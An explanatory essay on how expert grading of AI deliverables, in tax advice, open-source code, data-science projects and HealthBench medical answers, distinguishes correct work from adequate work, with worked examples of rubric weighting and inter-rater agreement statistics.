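# How Expert Grading of AI Work Separates Correct from Adequate

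## What graders must decide about a piece of professional work

Expert grading tests AI systems by having experienced professionals judge the documents, spreadsheets and plans the systems produce. Earlier tests relied mostly on questions with one right answer, which a computer could mark against a key. Nobody can write such a key for a legal memo or a lesson plan, so someone who knows the work has to read it and judge how good it is. Researchers and AI companies now publish many such results, and public statements about which jobs AI can do often rely on them.

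The experts grade deliverables, which are finished pieces of professional work handed to someone who will use them. A grader can find no mistakes in a deliverable and still not want to use it. Published results are hard to interpret largely because a score for being correct and a score for being good enough can look the same on a leaderboard.

### A correct answer with a missing deadline

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a family of benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems), includes a simple example in its tax edition, released in October 2026. A client named Anna plans to sell her condo, which she moved out of in August 2024, and asks whether closing in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. The AI concluded that either date would satisfy the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gain.

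That is true. Under the IRS's *Topic no. 701, Sale of your home*, a guidance page from the US tax agency, the seller must have owned the home and lived in it as a main home for at least two of the five years before the sale. The five-year window moves with the sale date. If Anna closes in October 2026, the window opens in October 2021 and, assuming she lived in the condo throughout, includes almost three years of residence. If she closes in January 2027, it includes about two years and seven months. Each further month of delay removes a month of residence, and around the end of August 2027 she drops below two years. If she sells after that, she could lose the whole exclusion.

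The AI never mentioned the August 2027 deadline. Home sales can fall through, buyers can lose their financing, and a seller who believes the timing makes no difference may well wait for a better offer. Surge ran the assignment five times on each of two models. OpenAI's Astra missed the deadline every time, and Anthropic's Opus found it every time. Five attempts are few, but a model with an even chance of finding the deadline would miss it five times in a row only about 3% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation for Astra's result.

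Three terms separate what was right in Astra's advice from what was wrong. *Correctness* means that a deliverable's checkable statements, calculations and format are right and that it follows the explicit instructions. The advice is correct because both dates qualify. *Depth* is how far the work deals with what a competent professional would see in the problem, including issues nobody asked about. The advice falls short on depth because it leaves out the August deadline, which follows from the same rule the AI had just applied. *Adequacy*, or fitness for purpose, means that the person who needs the deliverable could use it as is or after trivial changes.

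Whether Anna's advice is adequate is harder to judge, and two sensible graders could disagree. One might reason that she asked about two dates and got a reliable answer about both. Another might reason that she wanted to know when to sell, so the advice had to include the date by which she must. Surge takes the stricter view, that an adviser should raise a consequential issue even if the client does not know to ask. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2014) gives that view some support by requiring a practitioner who gives written tax advice to consider the relevant facts that he or she "knows or reasonably should know". The rule concerns facts and circumstances, and lawyers could dispute whether it covers a future deadline. Still, its standard is what a reasonable practitioner should know, whether or not the client asks about it.

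Adequacy, unlike correctness, also depends on the user. If Anna had already signed a contract to close in October, she would have needed the deadline much less, and the same text might have been adequate. Work can also be adequate despite an error. If a memo misspells a street name, the client can fix it in seconds and use the memo.

### How Surge built and scored the test

The tax edition of DAYJOB has 50 assignments of this sort. Surge calls them environments because each one gives an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, opening files and using software) a client's records instead of a tidy question. The records total 1,789 files, with a median of 30 per assignment and a maximum of 123. Most are PDFs, and the rest include spreadsheets, emails and photographs. The assignments cover eight areas of practice, from family returns to international tax and corporate transactions.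 In each, the agent must hand in a tax return, workpapers, a technical review or client advice.

Some of the material tests correctness and some tests depth. One folder contains a photograph of a handwritten receipt for goods the client bought to resell. The agent has to read the amounts, reconcile them with spending records and work out their effect on inventory and cost of goods sold. Another folder belongs to a company that services industrial silos. Its dispatch log shows crews working in five states, although the owner assumes the company operates only in Alabama. An agent could flawlessly prepare the Alabama paperwork the client expects without examining the company's obligations in the other four states.

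Tax experts wrote the assignments, expected outcomes and grading criteria, and each task went through three layers of expert review. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of its task's criteria, which cover calculations, supporting evidence, consequential issues and the completed deliverable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, passing 10.8% of its attempts, while Claude Fable 5.1 passed 9.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 9.2%.

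These pass rates are low, but an attempt fails whether it satisfies 94% of its criteria or a tenth of them, so a pass rate of 10.8% does not mean that the failed attempts were mostly wrong. The order of the top three models is also less certain than it looks. If every model made five attempts at every assignment, as in Anna's case, each made 250 attempts, and Sonnet passed four more than Opus. Finding Anna's deadline also does not show that Opus is the more careful adviser in general. In a different assignment, a separating couple asked how to divide their retirement accounts, and Opus 5.5 told them that they were not legally married, which Surge describes as an unverified assumption.

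The 95% line lets an agent miss one criterion on a list of 20, none on a list of 19, and two on a list of 40. One of those two could be the deadline the client must meet to keep her exclusion, yet an unweighted count gives a fatal omission the same effect on the score as a cosmetic one. Vals AI, which runs a rival test of tax research, deals with this by marking roughly 40% of its checks as must-pass, for elements that a correct answer cannot leave out.

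Vals AI's *TaxEval*, an older test that puts tax questions to a model and scores the answers, gives a sense of how much the assignment matters. The leading model had reached 80.38% by September 2026, and Vals has stopped running the test on new releases because performance had saturated. Part of the gap between 80% and 11% surely reflects the difference between knowing tax law and practising it. But the two tests also set different standards for acceptable work, and nobody has scored the same work both ways, so the size of that part is unknown.

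Surge also has a commercial stake in the result. It supplies training data and human evaluations to AI developers, and its blog describes work for Microsoft and for Anthropic, whose models took the top three places. The best model fails the test nine times in ten, which is good advertising for a firm that sells ways to improve models. Readers don't have to trust Surge about Anna's case, because they can check the two-year rule on the tax agency's page, but the pass rates depend on criteria that Surge's experts chose.

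### Four ways to grade the same advice

Suppose an experienced tax adviser reviews Astra's answer to Anna. There are four common ways to turn the adviser's opinion into data, and not all of them would record the missing deadline.

In *holistic grading* the adviser reads the whole answer and gives it one overall score, perhaps four out of five. This is quick and lets the adviser take account of anything they notice, including problems no one foresaw, but it also lets the adviser rush. Schools and examination boards have long used holistic scores for student writing, and Gardiner (2004), in *The Impact of Essay Features on Initial Impressions and Final Assessments*, describes the standing complaint that raters read superficially and settle on a score from their first impression before they have finished. Astra's answer makes a good first impression because it is accurate and responsive, and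 an adviser in a hurry could give it high marks without working out when the five-year window closes.

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, often weighted, against which the grader scores the deliverable. One line might read "states that both dates meet the residence test" and another "warns that eligibility ends around the end of August 2027". Even hurried graders will look for the deadline if the rubric includes that second line, but someone has to think of it beforehand. A rubric measures depth only as far as its author understood the problem, and an agent that spots a real issue outside the list gets no credit for it.

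In a *pairwise comparison* the grader sees two deliverables for the same task and says which is better, or that they tie. A grader who saw Astra's answer next to Opus's would notice at once that only one gives the deadline. *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, used this method to compare AI work with that of human professionals across 44 occupations. The usual summary is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the grader prefers the AI deliverable. Some publications add ties to the wins, which can change the figure a good deal. A win rate doesn't measure adequacy, because a grader can prefer one of two memos and be unwilling to send either. If both answers had left out the August 2027 deadline, the grader would have chosen between them on other grounds, quite possibly formatting.

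In the last method, *accept or reject*, graders judge adequacy directly by deciding whether the client, the employer or whoever maintains the software would take the work. The resulting acceptance rate comes closest to what a buyer of professional work wants to know, but it leaves out nearly all other information. A rejection for a missed deadline counts the same as one for a wrong sum. Each grader also sets their own standard for acceptance, and these standards may differ.

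### Agreement, and agreement by luck

That last difficulty affects all four methods to some degree, so careful studies have two or more people grade the same work and report how often they reach the same verdict. The simplest measure of this inter-rater agreement is a percentage. If two graders each judge the same 100 memos, the percentage is the number of memos on which their verdicts match.

| | Grader B accepts | Grader B rejects |
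|---|---|---|
| **Grader A accepts** | 80 | 8 |
| **Grader A rejects** | 8 | 4 |

The two graders agree on 84 of the 100 memos, accepting 80 and rejecting four. Most of that agreement could arise by chance, because each grader accepts 88 memos. If each accepted memos at random 88% of the time, both would accept about 77% of them (0.88 × 0.88) and both would reject about 1% (0.12 × 0.12), so they would agree on about 79%.

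Kappa corrects for agreement that occurs by chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives its general form as observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by the largest possible value of that difference.

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.84 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79) ≈ 0.24

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance. The two graders' kappa is about 0.25. Many medical researchers would call that "fair", following a scale by Landis and Koch that uses the word for anything from 0.21 to 0.40, though *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of agreement over broken shoulders, concedes that the categories are arbitrary. The table is more informative than the label. At least one grader rejected 20 of the memos, but both rejected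 only four of those, so neither grader does much to confirm the other's judgment of which work is inadequate.

However, kappa also depends on how varied the work is. Suppose that half the memos in a different pile of 100 are poor, and that both graders accept 42, both reject 42, and each alone accepts eight. They still agree on 84%, but chance agreement is now only 50%, so kappa rises to 0.68 even though neither grader has improved. Vanbelle and colleagues warn that kappa can be near zero despite 85% agreement when the cases are much alike. As AI models improve, graders will accept most of what they see, and kappa may fall for that reason alone.

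Kappa also depends on how chance agreement is defined. The calculation above uses Cohen's kappa, which estimates chance agreement from each grader's own acceptance rate. Another version assumes that a guessing grader tosses a fair coin, and on that assumption the original 100 memos also yield 0.68. A published kappa is hard to interpret unless it comes with the name of its version and the raw percentages.

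For scores on a numerical scale, such as marks out of ten, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) defines it in general terms as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. When different graders score the same deliverables, a value near 1 means the scores vary mainly because the deliverables differ in quality, and a value below 0.5 means error and differences between graders account for more of the variation than quality does.

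### Fifty-three readers and three hundred essays

None of these statistics explains why graders disagree. A 1961 study of student writing examined the reasons more deeply than most recent work on AI has. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton gave 300 papers by college freshmen to 53 distinguished readers from six groups: English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The readers graded on a nine-point scale without a common standard, because the researchers wanted to see how much opinions differ when nobody tries to suppress the differences.

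Of the 300 papers, 94% received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and no paper received fewer than five. These figures slightly overstate the disagreement, because with 53 readers, a single unusual grade can widen the range a paper received. The median correlation between readers, which does not have that weakness, was 0.31, so one reader's grades typically accounted for about a tenth of the variation in another's. Similarity among the papers can't explain this result, as it might explain a low kappa, because the researchers had chosen students of widely varying ability.

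Diederich and colleagues then applied factor analysis, a statistical technique that here grouped together readers whose grades tended to rise and fall on the same papers. They found a substantial core of agreement about general merit, and beyond it five "schools of thought". The five differed in what they rewarded:

- ideas, including their relevance, clarity, development and persuasiveness
- form, meaning organization and analysis
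- flavor, which covered style, interest and sincerity
- mechanics, chiefly errors of grammar and punctuation
- wording, the choice and arrangement of words

A reader who grades mainly on mechanics and one who grades mainly on ideas could both read an essay attentively, apply their standards faithfully, and give it marks four grades apart.

Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, so the schools of thought did not simply follow the professions. A lawyer's grades, for example, were on the whole a little closer to an English teacher's than to another lawyer's. Recruiting a panel of experts with the same job title therefore does not guarantee that they share a standard.

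The exact number and names of the five schools are probably the least secure part of the 1961 analysis. The finding that readers differed systematically, and not only at random, is more secure. An earlier and much smaller analysis offers weak support. In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) compared 20 readers on 38 essays and found considerable general agreement along with three faint groupings, which they admitted could be accidental. Haswell, in *Paul B. Diederich?*, a review of a collection of Diederich's mostly unpublished pieces, argues that these writings call for a new interpretation of the 1961 analysis.

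Graders disagree for at least two reasons, which call for different remedies. Some are careless and misread, get tired, or give a B on Tuesday to work that got a C on Monday. Others are consistent but have different values, so they want something else from the work. In the 1961 study, more than half of the variability in grades came from random error and individual readers' preferences combined, and the researchers could not fully separate the two.

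Giving graders the same work twice helps distinguish unreliable graders from those with a different standard. A grader who contradicts their own earlier verdicts is unreliable, while one who repeats them and still differs from colleagues probably has a different standard. Agreement figures from a single round cannot show this. In a worked example from Vanbelle and colleagues, five obstetricians classify 20 heart-rate recordings as normal or abnormal. Pairs of them agree 73% of the time on average, but 88% when one doctor, E, is excluded. E calls 60% of the recordings abnormal, against 30% to 45% for the others, but greater caution alone does not explain the disagreement. A doctor who was merely more cautious would flag everything a colleague flagged and more, whereas E must have called normal three of the seven recordings that doctor D called abnormal. E may be looking for something different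 or may be erratic, and only a second round would show which.

More time, better pay and second readings reduce carelessness, but they don't resolve differences in values, so someone has to decide which standard applies. Whoever writes the rubric often makes that decision without saying so. If the criteria for Anna's advice include a line about the August 2027 deadline, graders who would have split over whether the advice is adequate will agree almost perfectly on whether it satisfies that line. Their agreement shows that the instruction was clear, but whoever wrote the rubric has already decided for them whether advice without the deadline is good enough.

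Averaging over several graders has a similar limit. Given a typical correlation of 0.31 between single readers, the Spearman–Brown formula for pooled scores implies that the average grade from five readers would correlate at about 0.69 with the average from five others of the same mix. Averaging largely cancels random slips but not the preferences that the five readers share. A panel that happened to come mostly from the school of mechanics would therefore produce repeatable grades that rewarded clean punctuation.

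## Software that passes its tests but would not be merged

Software projects routinely judge the correctness and adequacy of the same piece of work separately. A programmer who wants to change an open-source project submits a *pull request*, a set of edits with an explanation. Automated tests run the changed code on chosen inputs and compare the results with those expected. Then a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads the edits and decides whether to merge them into the official code. Besides the behaviour that the tests check, the maintainer has to consider whoever will later read, extend and repair the code.

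Most coding benchmarks record only whether code passes tests, because a computer can easily run them thousands of times. One of the best known is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real open-source projects. A model edits the code to fix each problem and gets credit if the result passes tests taken from the human fix. A score of 60% means that the model's code passed the tests for 60% of the problems, but it may not have resolved all of them. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has twice had people review model-written code to check whether passing the tests means that a problem is resolved.

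### Fifteen attempts, none ready to merge

METR's *Research Update* (2025) is now mostly of historical interest, because it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model several generations old. METR took 18 tasks from two large projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The tasks had taken human maintainers 20 minutes to four hours each, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent could not see the tests, which came from the maintainers' pull requests.

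The agent passed those tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR picked one attempt per task at random and reviewed 15 of them by hand. None was fit to merge as it stood. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes to repair the average attempt. For attempts that had passed the tests, the estimate was 26 minutes, about a third of the time a maintainer had taken to do the whole job.

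The list of defects is more useful than the finding that no attempts were mergeable. Eleven of the 15 attempts had failed the tests, so their rejection was expected, and the comparison between correctness and adequacy depends on the other four. If half of all test-passing attempts were mergeable, all four would still be rejected about 6% of the time.

| Defect | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
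|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, linting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

One task was to write a function that cuts up text by the characters a reader sees, so that a family emoji counts as one character even though the computer stores it as several. The agent's function passed every human-written test, and METR judged it functionally identical to the maintainers' version. But the agent did not write adequate tests or documentation, and it rebuilt a character count that the library already provided. METR estimated that fixing these problems would take 15 minutes.

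METR's prompt told the agent to run any linting steps it found (automatic checks for style and likely mistakes), so some of the formatting problems may be failures to follow instructions, which are failures of correctness rather than of unspoken standards. But the prompt did not ask for the project's usual documentation, so the agent had to infer from the surrounding code that the maintainers would expect it.

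### Four maintainers and 296 changes

METR's staff had to guess what the maintainers of stdlib and Hypothesis would accept. For a follow-up, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing framework pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written for 95 problems. METR did not tell them who had written each change. They either accepted each change or requested revisions, and gave their main reason for each rejection. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, a defect that all four test-passing attempts had shared in 2025.

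The maintainers still accepted only a third to a half as many changes as the tests had passed. On average, a model scored 35 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests.

However, the same maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that their projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this as noise in the reviewing and reports every score as a share of that human baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 34/68, or 50%. The adjustment shrinks the average gap between test scores and maintainer scores from 35 points to 24. METR's main finding is that roughly half of the test-passing changes would not be merged even after this adjustment.

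The human baseline matters more than the drop from 35 to 24 suggests. The maintainers rejected between 50 and 67 of every 100 AI changes that passed the tests, and they would reject about 32 of every 100 human changes that had once been merged. They would therefore reject accepted human work between half and two-thirds as often as they rejected the AI's. The raw rejection rate overstates the AI's shortcomings because a good deal of it reflects inconsistency among maintainers.

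The adjustment has two weaknesses. Dividing by 68% makes sense if maintainers err only by rejecting good work. If they also accept some bad work, the AI's adjusted scores are too high. The baseline is also uncertain. It is based on 47 changes, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. At those extremes, a model with a raw rate of 34% would have an adjusted score of 62% or 42%. The gap is large enough to remain despite these weaknesses, but I would not put much weight on its exact size.

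The comparison with humans was also uneven, because human contributors usually revise their work after a reviewer comments, while the models had one attempt. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The maintainers could also have recognised some of the old human fixes, which would have raised the human baseline.

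The choice of grader greatly changes METR's best-known statistic, the *time horizon*, which is the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about eight minutes when graded by the maintainers. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified vary too little in length for precise estimates, but METR considers it a solid finding that the tests greatly overstate the time horizon. It is much less sure whether performance as judged by maintainers is also improving more slowly than test scores, a result that weakened when METR looked only at the models that led the field on release.

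### Newer models and written standards

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study, and coding models have improved greatly since. No one seems to have repeated the blind review with models released in 2026. A straightforward repeat would also be less informative now. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends abandoning the benchmark because it is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models' training data may have included the problems or their solutions.

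The closest thing to a later test is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain and wrote criteria for merging a change, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse any change that failed them. Others cover qualities such as style and readability that would not necessarily stop a merge. A change that fails any blocker scores zero; otherwise, it gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets. Tests, scripts and an LLM judge apply the criteria, so maintainers don't have to read each new model's code.

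Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October with larger tasks and more blockers, scores Claude Opus 5.5 at 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%, and Grok 4.7, the next model in its published comparison, at 28.6%. These figures are not acceptance rates. A change that clears every blocker can score at most 100%, so Opus must have cleared them all in at least 45.5% of its attempts, and probably in more. That is a respectable result on tasks chosen to be hard, but it can't be compared with METR's percentages, which come from different tasks and from people reading the code. Cognition also has a commercial interest in showing that coding agents still have room to improve.

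Merged code may itself be inadequate. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged. Closer review often found subtle cases that the merged code handled badly, and one automated audit found a security vulnerability, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. Some of the 15 human changes that METR's maintainers turned down may have deserved rejection.

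### Are maintainers just fussy?

One objection is that maintainers can be particular about names, comments and the placement of brackets, and a company with a deadline might use code that a maintainer would send back. If so, the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions reflects each project's conventions, and the AI's work was adequate for most purposes.

METR's category of code quality includes bad style and departures from a project's conventions, and GPT-5 did markedly worse on it than the Anthropic models. The gap between passing tests and being fit to merge also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so it is unclear whether pytest has stricter standards or just had a stricter maintainer. METR split the scikit-learn changes between that project's two maintainers instead of giving both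 the same ones, so the study has no kappa or other measure of how much two maintainers would agree.

Besides objecting to style, the maintainers rejected changes that failed to fix the reported problem or broke other code, which are correctness failures that the tests missed. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that many of the rejections were for such functional errors. METR also tried a more forgiving standard, which counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human fixes met an 80% bar, so most minor objections do not make a change fail. The models still scored about 24 points lower under this standard than on the tests, before any adjustment for the human baseline.

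Tests can also impose arbitrary requirements. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) examined 90 AI-written changes to Django, a Python framework for building websites. All had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but 60 had failed a stricter set. The researchers checked by hand and found that eight of those 60 were correct. In seven cases, the stricter test required a detail that nobody had specified, such as the name of a helper function or the wording of a message. In the eighth, the test itself was broken. Three of the 30 changes that had passed both sets mishandled an input that no test covered. According to OpenAI, tests can be too strict because developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution.

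The best evidence on the objection comes from *SWE-Gate*, in which He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove taste from the comparison. They collected requests that reviewers had made on real pull requests and discarded those about formatting, naming, typos or documentation alone, leaving requirements that a computer could test. One request that few people would call a matter of taste concerned a new feature for Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. The feature worked but altered a public interface. The reviewer pointed out that this would break existing uses and suggested adding a new parameter instead.

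The researchers then used language models to plant bugs in other projects where similar requirements applied, and checked the resulting 303 tasks by hand. Each task has one test for the bug and another for the reviewer's requirement. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fixed 227 of the bugs, but 67 of those fixes (30%) broke the requirement, even though the prompt had stated it. Across four models, 221 of 644 working fixes broke the stated requirement. When the prompt left the requirement out, GPT-5.5 broke it in 45% of its working fixes. Stating the requirement therefore reduced the failures, but most of them remained. Breaking a stated requirement is a failure to follow instructions, so testing only for the bug can miss incorrect work as well as work that lacks depth.

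SWE-Gate does not show how often this happens in ordinary work, because He and colleagues deliberately kept requirements that a natural, working fix could violate, which pushes the rate up. Half the tasks also involve how a program reports errors. In one, the error message has to name the unsupported data type, which a sceptic could reasonably call a nicety.

Some cases are hard to classify even with full information. In a FrontierCode task, the model had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the rest directly to the screen's error output. Users would see the same text either way, but the maintainer made this a blocker because the function might change. If someone later redirected warnings to a file, for example, only the first line of a multi-line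 warning would go to the file, and the rest would stay on the screen. As with Anna's tax advice, adequacy depends on the user. Someone who needed the program for an afternoon would have no reason to care about this flaw, but the maintainer has to keep maintaining the code.

Taste and inconsistency probably explain a fair part of METR's raw gap, but they don't explain all of it. A maintainer may reject code because it is wrong in a way the tests missed, because it will cause trouble later, or because the maintainer would have written it differently. METR's record of the reasons for rejection helps to tell these cases apart.

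### When there is nothing to run

Engineers often write a design document before they build a system. It sets out the options they considered, the trade-offs between them, the constraints, and what should happen when a part fails. Tests can't check a design document, so another engineer has to read and judge it, much as an employer judges a research plan. None of the coding studies above graded design documents. The Pydantic case comes closest, since the reviewer objected to a design decision, but SWE-Gate could include such objections only by turning them into tests. SWE-Gate leaves requirements that can't readily be turned into tests to future work. Success at repairing an existing program, where a model can copy the conventions, is weak evidence that it can plan a new one.

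*Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (Hughes and Alexander, 2026) gives some idea of what happens when a deliverable combines code with written judgement. The study started with 40 projects by undergraduates at the University of Toronto, who each chose a public dataset from the city, cleaned it, tested it and wrote a short paper about it. Two human experts marked the projects on a 45-point rubric with 17 categories, settling disagreements by discussion. Hughes and Alexander used those marks to tune an automated grader built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The automated grader, not the experts, then scored five projects from each of seven AI models.

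Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 85% and GPT-5.2 averaged 82%, both above the 80% line that separates a B+ from an A− in the course. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 78%, and the older GPT-4o averaged 32%. The models had more help than the students in some respects. They chose from three datasets instead of the city's whole collection, worked through nine separate steps, and could retry a step when their code produced an error. Five projects per model are too few for a firm ranking.

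Whether a project clears the 80% line depends on the grader. When Hughes and Alexander had two models grade the 40 student projects, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an average of 25.4 points and GPT-5.2 gave 20.3. The models ranked the projects similarly, with a correlation of 0.85, but their averages differed by about five points, or 11 percentage points. If GPT-5.2 were equally severe on the AI projects, Opus would drop to about 74%, a B+ or worse.

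The models did best on parts with a clear template. Many had perfect or near-perfect marks for their titles. Opus averaged 2.93 out of 3 for its data tests but only 2.8 out of 4 for its abstracts, and no model got full marks for abstracts. Many models also had trouble explaining measurement, meaning how something in the world becomes an entry in a dataset. One of the datasets recorded deaths of people experiencing homelessness, and a reader would need to know how the city learns of a death and decides that it belongs in the count. Hughes and Alexander write that the weaker introductions and discussions had the "right words" and were not badly written, but did not communicate much information.

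The rubric penalises this only slightly. Explaining measurement is worth two points, the same as the title. A paper that said nothing about measurement and earned two of the four points for discussion, which the rubric gives for a "shallow" interpretation, could still score 91% if everything else were perfect.

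## How rubrics are written, weighted and checked: health and business work

Rubric writers can give more points to what matters more, so that a title doesn't count as much as an explanation. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, does this on a large scale. It tests how well language models answer health questions from clinicians and the public.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message that the model must answer. Physicians wrote the criteria. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a similar Chinese benchmark, reports 262 physicians and 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. Most criteria belong to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" recur across many. These cover behaviour that physicians broadly agreed on, such as sending someone with dangerous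 symptoms to emergency care.

HealthBench puts every criterion under one of five headings. Accuracy and instruction following concern correctness. Completeness and context awareness are closer to depth, because they cover omitted risks, next steps and questions the model should have asked. The fifth heading is communication quality. HealthBench adds all five into one score, so an answer can make up for a lack of depth with correct facts and clear prose.

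A criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Positive points reward something the answer should do, and negative points penalise misinformation, harmful advice or a serious omission. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, set out the calculation:

score = (positive points earned − penalties incurred) / (all positive points available)

Penalties can push a score below zero, and clipping replaces a negative score with zero. Ravichandran and colleagues clip the score of each answer, so a dangerous answer that scores below zero counts the same as a useless one that scores zero. HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's newer test built on clinicians' questions, clips only the average over all answers, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that compares medical benchmarks. If a model scores 80% on one answer and −40% on another, clipping each answer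 gives an average of 40%, while clipping only the average gives 20%.

### One missing referral, three scores

Imagine that a woman writes to a chatbot about her father. An hour ago his right arm went weak and his speech slurred, and ten minutes later he was fine. She asks what could have caused it. The chatbot explains, accurately and in plain words, that he may have had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to part of the brain. It mentions other possible causes and describes the tests a doctor would order. But it doesn't tell her to get him to emergency care immediately, although a full stroke can follow within days.

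Here are three invented rubrics for that answer. They differ only in how they treat the missing referral.

| Criterion | Met? | Light referral | Heavy referral | Heavy referral and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a transient ischaemic attack as a likely cause | Yes | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Mentions other plausible causes | Yes | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Describes the tests a doctor would order | Yes | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
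| Uses plain language | Yes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Tells her to seek emergency care now | No | 0 of 5 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Penalty for giving no urgent referral | Applies | none | none | −10 |
| **Score** | | **20/25 = 80%** | **20/30 = 67%** | **10/30 = 33%** |

The same answer scores well under the first rubric, middling under the second and poorly under the third. Raising the referral's positive weight has a limited effect, because the answer keeps the 20 points it earned elsewhere. The referral would need a weight above 20 to bring the score under 50%, and HealthBench's scale stops at 10. The penalty lowers the score more, but its effect shrinks if the rubric adds criteria that the answer meets. Another 20 points' worth of them would raise the score under the third rubric from 33% to 60%.

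Real rubrics vary as much as the invented ones. Ravichandran and colleagues, who work for the company behind a medical assistant called Dr. Info, describe two answers it gave to clinicians whose patients were rapidly getting worse. Neither answer told the clinician to call for emergency help. In the first case, a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis was running short of oxygen. The answer failed to earn five of the ten available points because of the omission, but had no points deducted, so it scored 50%. In the second, a patient with haemophilia was bleeding into a joint. The answer earned seven of 25 points for recommending fluids and lost ten for not directing the clinician to emergency help, so its score was −12%, which clipping raised to zero.

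*GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival medical benchmark, objects that the people who set HealthBench's weights gave no transparent reason for ranking one element above another. GAPS derives its own criteria from published clinical guidelines. A guideline can settle whether the father needs urgent care, which is an advantage over relying on one physician's opinion. Guidelines may be less able to settle the weights, since strong evidence for a recommendation doesn't show how much harm an answer does by leaving it out.

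### Checking the grader against physicians

Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but a language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether each answer meets them. OpenAI checked those decisions against 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709.

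F1 measures how well a grader handles one verdict, such as "not met". It combines two shares, the share of the grader's "not met" verdicts that are correct and the share of the physicians' "not met" verdicts that the grader also gives. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Because the physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, a grader that always gave that verdict would agree with them just as often, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

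*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical summaries in Google's search results, repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 cases and got 0.707, close to the original 0.709. The original score is also comparable to human performance. Physicians agreed with one another between 55% and 75% of the time, and the model agreed with physicians within the same range.

The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the cause. The identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so differences in how strict the doctors were are not the main cause. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. That remainder could still reflect schools of thought like those Diederich and colleagues found among essay readers, since doctors who are equally strict on average can be strict about different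 things.

The odds that physicians disagreed were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. Genuine medical uncertainty had no such effect. Future test writers could reduce disagreement somewhat by adding the missing facts, although missing context and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of the variation.

The check is narrower than its size suggests. It covers only the 34 consensus criteria, while nearly all of HealthBench's criteria each apply to a single conversation. It also tests only the verdict on each criterion. Two graders who agreed on every line of the invented rubrics above would still give the woman's answer 80% under one rubric and 33% under the other.

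### HealthBench in late 2026

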